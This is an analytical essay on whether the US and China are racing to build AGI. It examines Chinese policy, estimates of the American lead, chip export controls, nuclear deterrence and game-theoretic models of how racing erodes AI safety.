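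China can limit America's options even if the two countries aren't racing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America should slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't. China might refuse to slow down even if Beijing has no interest in AGI. A government that sees AI as the new electricity has no obvious reason to stop deploying it because Americans are worried about superintelligence. Critics who show that China isn't racing still have to explain what it would do if America paused.

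The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and another think tank that helped shape Biden's chip policy. The article criticises organisations that share its funder, which is mildly reassuring. Its claims about China also rest on published documents that anyone can check, unlike Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

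### The Chinese version of the argument

Chinese commentators make a similar accusation against Americans who want to slow down. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump's officials rejected it, the Global Times, a tabloid owned by the party's *People's Daily*, reported that both sides wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that a leader who is finding it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose enormous investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the calls to slow down, condemned "fear-mongering".

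Amodei's proposal makes the suspicion easy to understand. He asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down. Qian, who wrote the paper and studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that China was supposed to fall behind first and that the American slowdown might never come.

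But someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI, and also distrusted the CCP, would ask for the same things. Ma's prediction that "no company will actually slow down" was already wrong, since OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work in August. The paper's experts have interests too, since Chinese companies need not accept any limits if the warnings are only a trick. The same article includes a boast that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed to 2.7%. American companies could best answer the charge by offering to accept limits that inspectors from both countries could check, because such limits would hold back the leader at least as much as the follower.

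## Would coming first give a country lasting control?

China may not be racing to build AGI today, but it could start. Americans who want to race fear that the country that comes second would stay behind permanently. If the loser could build its own AGI within a year, coming second would be harmful but survivable. The argument for racing therefore depends on the winner gaining a decisive strategic advantage and keeping it.

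### How a lead of months could become permanent

Today a seven-month lead means that the follower reaches the leader's present level in about seven months. AGI could do AI research, which would make the same lead a bigger advantage. If a leader's AGI makes its research ten times as fast, the leader makes 70 months of progress at the old pace in the seven months before the follower builds the same AGI. The follower then works ten times as fast too, so it is still seven months behind, but the gap in technology has grown from seven months of progress at the old pace to almost six years. If each new system speeds up research further, the gap keeps widening.

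The leader would then turn its technology into military power. AGI systems could look for weaknesses in an enemy's software, design cheap autonomous weapons and plan how to use them. They might also find the missiles and submarines the enemy relies on to retaliate. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War at at least 20 years. To turn a seven-month lead into a 20-year one, AGI would have to speed up research about 34 times. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but he thought a much shorter lead in superintelligence might be enough.

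Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI also think that superintelligence could let one state dominate the rest, but they expect other states to prevent it. In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025 proposal, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each power would hold back because it knew that its rivals would sabotage any project that got too close to superintelligence. The three call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they conclude that states should deter one another instead of racing.

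### A finish line or a long lead?

An army with machine guns can slaughter an army with muskets, but not one with slightly slower machine guns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about AI: a country at capability level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. If so, reaching AGI first would not by itself give a country lasting control. It would have to get far ahead and stay there while its rivals did everything they could to catch up.

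A country that came second could try to catch up by stealing the winner's model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, only level 5 protects a company from a powerful state's most determined attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that they could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. But a stolen AGI would still need chips to run on. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, China could run roughly a sixteenth as many copies, and the American copies would keep improving.

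Imitating the leader takes fewer resources than stealing from it. Each advance at the frontier may need more computing power than the last, while followers can use methods that the leader has already proved. They can also distil the leader's models. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A leader that kept its AGI secret would stop the distillation but lose the income from selling access.

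An intelligence explosion might overcome all these obstacles, but it would also give people less time to check each system before it built the next. That would make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate other countries.

Because of these doubts, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is also what each state gets if both hold back. A state that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing. They admit that the numbers are crude. Even with these payoffs, a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

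### Would nuclear weapons protect the loser?

The winner could give orders to China only if it could threaten China without fearing nuclear retaliation. China has roughly 600 warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed 99% of them, six would be left, and each could destroy much of a city. Missile defences might stop some or all of the six, but a president would have to risk several cities on an untested plan.

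AI could weaken this protection. Better analysis of satellite and sensor data might reveal where a rival hides its submarines and mobile missiles, and swarms of autonomous weapons might cut its leaders off from their forces. But the leading country would need to do all this almost perfectly before its rival caught up, and be confident that it had succeeded. The rival could respond with simple measures, such as building more missiles or decoys.

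Nuclear weapons would probably protect the country that lost the race from conquest, even if it fell far behind in everything else. The Soviet Union had a much weaker economy than the United States in the 1980s, but nobody invaded it. Nuclear weapons would be less useful against economic and diplomatic pressure. If China's customers and allies all came to depend on American AGI, Beijing could hardly threaten nuclear war to get them back.

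### Invention and use

The first country to use a new military technology may not keep its advantage. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France, which had more tanks, partly by using its own better. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, two scholars of technology and international politics, studied earlier general-purpose technologies in a 2023 paper that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite. The study led them to doubt that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and AGI would not quickly build the factories to make them.

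In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND divide the contest into five races. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first, the race to invent AGI, but is in a weaker position in the next three: using AI in national security, spreading it through the economy, and supplying the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid.

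They point out that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy technology slowly, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run all night without workers. So an American AGI might design a better drone, but China might build far more drones that are good enough.

AGI itself could narrow some of these gaps, for instance by designing American factories or helping officials adopt new software. Some of China's advantages are also less useful than they look. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that this can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory. The argument that using AGI matters more than inventing it first is strongest if the lead is short, because a country that had AGI for ten years could build the factories it lacked.

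### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the American lead depend on who measures it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index and estimates how long ago American models reached the level of today's Chinese ones. CAISI (2026) does much the same with its own set of tests. The 2.7% gap that the Global Times boasted of comes from Stanford's AI Index. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces it to Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a figure that Bloomberg Intelligence took from LiveBench, a set of automatically scored tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

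| Measure | Date | Gap behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| LiveBench | September 2026 | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models against closed ones | average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
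| CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) | June 2026 | about 6 months |

The percentages are the least informative figures. In March the best American model had an Arena rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. But the scale's zero is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. A 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This could help a company predict which chatbot its customers would like, but it is very little evidence of which country could automate AI research first.

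The choice of tests matters just as much. V4 Pro was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest from 2024, so the contest could no longer distinguish between them. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. A developer can prepare its model for a public test but not for one it hasn't seen. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai has a particular reason to care about public scores because they affect its share price. CAISI isn't neutral either, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

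Even on a single index, the size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models at four months, and also at 8 points. It estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big release, an open-weight model may match the leader of four months ago and still trail the new leader by much more than four months of normal progress.

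Chinese models also do worse on long tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world at the time, but by mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models. An AGI would have to work through long projects by itself, so results like the network attack are more relevant to this question than a chatbot's popularity.

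A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models trailed American ones by six to eight months for most of 2026. David Sacks put the gap at six to nine months, as 80,000 Hours reports, and concluded that "every month counts". The gap seems to have narrowed until the summer. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's Hardware said the gap might be widening to nine months. All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, and companies may have better ones they have not released.

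### What do chip controls add?

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated that America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, of which Chinese labs win back roughly half through distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13–14 months behind if it could not follow American labs closely, and is 6–7 months behind now. The two estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk draws on the institute's work.

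ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. Besides distilling American models, Chinese labs can copy proven methods, buy the same training materials for less, read American researchers' blogs or benefit from spying. If American labs released their models six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from them. The 13–14 months may therefore be a better estimate of the lead a secretive AGI project would have, if it could also keep out spies.

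None of these estimates shows what export controls add by themselves. American companies would have more chips even without the controls, because they spend far more. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American cloud companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. A rough estimate of what the controls add can start from the sixteenfold advantage, which is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same, each adds a little over three months. The difference in spending could account for nearly three of the four. But the controls also hold Chinese spending down, because companies can't buy all the chips they want, so a reasonable guess is that the controls are responsible for one or two doublings, which would add between three and six and a half months. Copying would cut that by about half.

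Recent events are consistent with a gain of a few months. After a scandal over the supply of Nvidia chips, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu then delayed its releases for lack of chips. Its estimate that the gap could grow to nine months assumes that American labs also block distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst is more sceptical of the controls, because Chinese developers keep getting more out of their hardware.

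Export controls on chips might matter more once AGI exists, since the number of chips would limit how many artificial researchers, engineers and hackers each country could run. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

### What would the winner do with its year?

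In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern grants that the United States might well reach AGI a year before China, and then asks, "Then what?" China would see that AGI was possible, learn something about how to build it and start a crash programme. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say in advance how they would use the year before that programme succeeded. He does not accept "ask the AGI" as an answer, because the AGI's advice would not help if the government would refuse to carry out every workable plan.

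The United States has held a lead like this before, as the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its forces, but no president did so, and the two countries became nuclear rivals.

**Coercion** would mean ordering China to shut down its project and bombing the data centres if it refused. This might work if AGI had already made Chinese retaliation impossible. Otherwise it could lead to nuclear war, and China would have strong reasons to hide its project or strike first. The United States would also have to keep inspecting China for ever, because somebody could start another project.

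**Sabotage** is less drastic. American AGIs might break into Chinese labs, corrupt their training runs and damage their equipment. The Stuxnet virus, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but within a few years Iran had many more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars, and that AI may help defenders find their own weaknesses. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may need fewer large data centres, leaving saboteurs with more and smaller targets. The attacks would have to continue indefinitely, and China could retaliate in kind.

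**A negotiated settlement** would trade a share of AGI's benefits, or access to the system itself, for limits that both countries could check. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) urged Trump to seek a deal with China on AI well before anyone had won. A winner would have more to offer, but it would have to give up some of the advantage it had raced for, and it might find China less trusting. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once international inspections were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A July assessment from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) called binding agreements with real force "probably not possible right now" and recommended that each country reduce the risks for its own sake, whatever the other did.

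**Accepting a Chinese AGI** is the easiest course, and Gwern suspects that governments would take it by default. The winner's economy would grow by perhaps 10% for a year instead of the normal 2%, leaving it about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. The winner could also use the year to repair its software, strengthen its defences or slow down for safety. These gains are real, but it would have taken the risks of a race without getting the lasting control that was supposed to justify them.

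An American who would accept China getting AGI a year after the United States might still fear a year in which only China had it, because Beijing might choose coercion where Washington would not. That is a good reason to avoid being far behind but a weaker reason to be far ahead, since China would have the same fear of an American lead, and so a motive to attack before that lead became decisive.

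Gwern also asks who would carry out the plan. The official who favours sharing AGI with China may have left office before it exists, and the researcher who wants to use the lead for safety may have no say. A good plan for using the lead is worth much less if the people who made it can't expect to be in charge.

### Two AGIs, some months apart

A country could gain lasting control, but building AGI first would not be enough. AGI would have to speed up research enormously. The leading country would have to keep it secret and under control, then overcome nuclear deterrence and be willing to use its power, all before its rival caught up. On present evidence, it seems more likely that both countries would build AGI some months apart than that one would gain lasting control.

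In that case, an American victory would give the CCP's opponents only a few months before Chinese citizens were living under an AGI that obeyed the party. It also would not protect the world from careless Chinese developers. If each country had a 10% chance of losing control of its AGI, and the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 19%, whichever country came first. The United States would therefore have as much interest in the safety of China's AGI as in the safety of its own.

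People in other countries would be better off in one respect if both the United States and China had AGI. A Brazilian government that disliked Washington's terms could ask Beijing for better ones, much as India took aid from both sides during the Cold War. It would have less room to bargain during the months when only one country had AGI, and a longer American lead would prolong that period.

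## Does treating AI as a race make catastrophe more likely?

If the United States and China are likely to build AGI within months of each other, a race might affect how safely they build it more than who ends up with it. Critics of the national-security framing think talk of a race makes both countries less safe. They fear that developers will have less time for safety work, that governments will weaken their rules, that each country will speed up because it believes the other is doing so, and that one may attack before the other gets too far ahead.

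### Less time for safety work

If racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it at the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that people will know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of ability, including dangerous levels.

As advocates of speed say, researchers need powerful models to learn how to align them, but they also need time with those models. AI systems may soon do much of the safety research, and do it faster than people, but a lab trying to stay ahead would want the same systems to work on its next model. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so a country that races is betting that the problem is fairly easy.

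A developer also has little use for safety tests if it can't act on the results. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its best AI stays within the range of abilities that the developer knows how to handle. Testers can warn that the AI is about to leave that range, but the warning helps only if somebody slows down or stops, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in 2026. Its executives would have found that much harder if they had believed that two weeks might decide who ruled the world.

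Governments need time too. Computer science can't produce a treaty that keeps the loser of a race from going to war. Legislators and diplomats work slowly, and they need to know what developers are doing, but a race gives developers a reason to keep that secret.

### Weaker rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". People who hold it must assume that a lead gained by deregulating would last, that rules slow developers down a good deal, and that the lead would do more for national security than the rules did. Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, though such percentages are a poor measure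 of a lead.

His account of how the argument works is more persuasive. Legislators would normally weigh the burden of a safety test against the harm it might prevent, and could reasonably reach different answers. Once they think the country's survival depends on speed, even a month's delay seems too long. In January 2025, for example, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. The White House said such requirements threatened American technological leadership.

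Something similar may have happened in China. Its draft 2023 rules on generative AI would have required blanket licensing in advance and a standard of accuracy that developers could not meet. The government dropped both from the final version but kept the security assessments and the "core socialist values" requirement. Some scholars think it was trying to help Chinese companies compete. Abiri admits that the evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing does not hold open hearings on its rules. If the scholars are right, competition led Beijing to relax some burdens on developers while keeping the rules that protect the party.

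Some of the rules that developers escape would not have prevented a catastrophe. Looser copyright law, for example, has no obvious connection with losing control of an AI. The race argument also often fails to stop regulation, since California and New York have passed safety laws and the Senate refused to ban such laws. Opponents of SB 1047, a stronger California bill, warned that it would help China, but Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing it. The race framing has probably weakened some rules that matter for catastrophic risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

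### A security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer lead its rival to feel less safe and respond in kind. Officials in Beijing have to infer what American leaders intend from what they can see: a congressional commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI, the White House wants unchallenged dominance, and Washington restricts China's supply of chips. Many Americans regard the chip controls as defensive, but in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing everyone else's development. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software for itself.

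Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which Americans race because they think China is racing, and China then starts because Americans are. AI makes it easier to misjudge a rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way a spy satellite counts missile silos, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about which of them was stronger, so each might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

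American talk of a race does not seem to have had this effect on Beijing so far. Prominent Americans have been calling for a race to AGI since at least 2024, yet China has turned down Nvidia's chips and let its companies publish their best models. Chinese leaders may not have believed the talk, or may not have believed in AGI. That could change, since the party's theoretical journal warned about an intelligence explosion in November 2026. A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has more reason to worry when Americans promise to dominate the world.

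American actions probably matter more to Beijing than American speeches. If Washington stopped using the word "race" but kept tightening chip controls, Chinese officials would have little reason to feel safer.

### A reason to attack first

In their 2024 paper *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country about to lose the race has a strong motive to stop the winner by force. An American president who thought China was months away might consider bombing its data centres, and China's leaders might consider the same if the Americans were ahead. The belief that motivates the race therefore also makes war more likely. A supporter of racing can avoid this conclusion by arguing that superintelligence would be less decisive, but that also weakens the case for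 racing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack now. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over a data center that has done no obvious harm. But President Kennedy risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a president might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

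If Chinese leaders' doubts about AGI are helping to keep the peace, people who say that the first country to build it will rule the world are making war more likely by persuading those leaders to take it seriously. People who warn about superintelligence because they want everyone to slow down would be having the same effect, though they don't also promise that America will win.

A war could also start without either side deciding to stop the other's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government would be quicker to launch its nuclear weapons in a crisis if it thought AI had exposed them. It might also let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if the country's leaders had been killed, is a precedent. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

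### When would a rational state hold back?

The danger of a race doesn't by itself show that a state should stay out of it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 2 if both race. They lower this payoff to 1 because they think a race is much more dangerous than its supporters admit. But each state still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

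The table compares this version with others. All the payoffs are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's except the −1, which illustrates a race so dangerous that losing would be better.

| Version | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 2 each | Race | Race |
| More dangerous race | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 1 each | Race | Race |
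| Race worse than losing | 3 each | 4 and 0 | −1 each | Race | Hold back |
| Smaller prize | 3 each | 3 and 0 | 1 each | Either | Race |
| Gains from cooperation | 5 each | 3 and 0 | 1 each | Hold back | Race |

When mutual racing is worth less than 0, the game becomes "chicken", named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state wants to race if the other will give way, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never give way itself. Promising to win no matter what is a sensible tactic, but if both states make that promise and keep it, they both race, which is the worst outcome for each.

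The −1 version also makes holding back look safer than it is. If China raced alone and lost control of its AI, Americans could die as well, so the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back should be lower too. Whether to race then depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the game in a different way. Once they cut the payoff for racing alone to 3, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation could make both AI and war less dangerous. This produces a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to desert. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call the situation a trust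 dilemma.

In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. If that chance is *q*, holding back is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is less than two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 50% expects 2.5 from holding back and 2 from racing. If a year of speeches about winning raises its estimate to 75%, it expects 1.25 from holding back and 1.5 from racing, so it will race even if its rival's plans have not changed.

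Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, offering an agreement, or threatening to sabotage the rival's project. A hawk could fairly reply that Washington's worry is exactly that China will race regardless. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. Including it would strengthen their case.

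*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each accept a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the value of victory. If leaders believe the harm would be great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If the two are close and their leaders believe the harm would be low, both race. Between these cases, either a pause depends on trust or the leading state pauses while the other races to overtake it. Opponents of an American pause fear this last outcome, and in the model it can happen even when both states are rational.

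Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more likely to race if they think the winner takes everything, or if they are more certain that superintelligence is possible. People who call for a race usually make both claims.

Two sides may keep racing even if both want to stop. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company would prefer to stop if, and only if, its rivals did. When the companies cannot monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will quit first.

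### How enmity reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivals' feelings about each other affect the danger. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

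A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that both know the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, so it can expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore has to reduce its own safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens when *s* − *d* = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = *d*/*e*. If *d* is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

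| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in every row. If the leader is determined to win, how much safety it has to give up depends on the follower's enmity. With America ahead, the danger would therefore depend heavily on how much Beijing feared an American victory, and Americans who say they intend to dominate the world give Beijing more reason to fear one.

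The same formula also supports the case for a longer American lead. At an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, as halving the enmity would. But some ways of lengthening the lead, such as cutting off a rival's chips, may also make the rival more hostile. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4.

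Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and about 67% if every team knows them all. Constant reports about which country is ahead may therefore add to the pressure to take risks, although governments also need information to check that a rival is keeping its promises.

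The model leaves out a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more safety always means less speed, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that only the winner's safety matters. But a careless team that finished a few months after the winner could still cause a disaster. They also exclude enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

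Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races in which a lead makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and that revealing the rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk. The second finding weakens the earlier warning about information. But anyone who thinks a few months will decide the whole contest still has reason to worry, because the first finding suggests that such races are usually more dangerous.

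### Experiments on racing and framing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple AI race in pairs. Each round, a player moved forward one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely, which also paid more. The more often players chose the unsafe option, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

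The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict how safely they played either. The opponent's behaviour was a much better predictor. In one estimate, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 90%. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead. If governments behave the same way, a longer American lead would make American developers more careful and Chinese developers more reckless.

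These findings need confirmation, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions failed. The players also risked only their own rewards, while an uncontrolled AGI could harm everyone. Since every pair competed under the same rules, the experiment could not show whether calling something a race changes how people behave.

An older experiment did test the effect of a name. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma, called the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. The payoffs were identical, but about two-thirds of the students cooperated in the Community Game and about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Governments have advisers, intelligence reports and more time to think, so a name may affect them less.

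In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included an experiment on the AI race in a survey of 2,000 Americans. Some respondents read a nationalist message and others read about the risks of an arms race with China. Those who read about the risks agreed more with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI. This suggests that framing can affect public opinion, at least briefly, but governments don't always follow public opinion.

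### The missile gap and the German bomb

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how an imaginary race can create danger. Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By September 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that he had very few, and in October the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

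In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for this weakness and partly to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the American build-up, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet Union had been reacting to the American build-up.

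The fear of a German atomic bomb was more reasonable. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Refugee physicists knew how good their former colleagues were, and the following year they persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. But the German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat. Almost everyone else carried on, and in 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which was far from having one.

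The Manhattan Project physicists paid attention to safety even though they thought they were in a race. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity.

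Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that today's officials will make the opposite choice. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. AI developers are also worse off than the physicists, because nobody knows how to calculate whether a superintelligence will obey.

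### Would the danger exist anyway?

If everyone stopped talking about a race, the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan, spy on each other and want the better weapons. In the stag hunt, a state that trusts a rival who is racing gets a payoff of 0, so officials who have good evidence that China is racing to AGI ought to say so. The criticism of race talk is strongest when officials claim more than the evidence supports, and there is currently little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI first.

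American companies also compete with one another, and would do so even if China didn't exist. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know each other's capabilities allows a rough comparison. When those capabilities are fairly similar, the danger depends on enmity multiplied by one more than the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two countries with an enmity of 1, since 0.5 × 6 and 1 × 3 both equal 3. A government that merged its companies into one national project would reduce the number of racers, but it might not reduce the danger if the two remaining racers were more hostile to each other.

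Congress could slow all the American companies at once, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. The story of a race with China also makes the race among American companies harder to control, because each company can use it to oppose rules that would bind them all.

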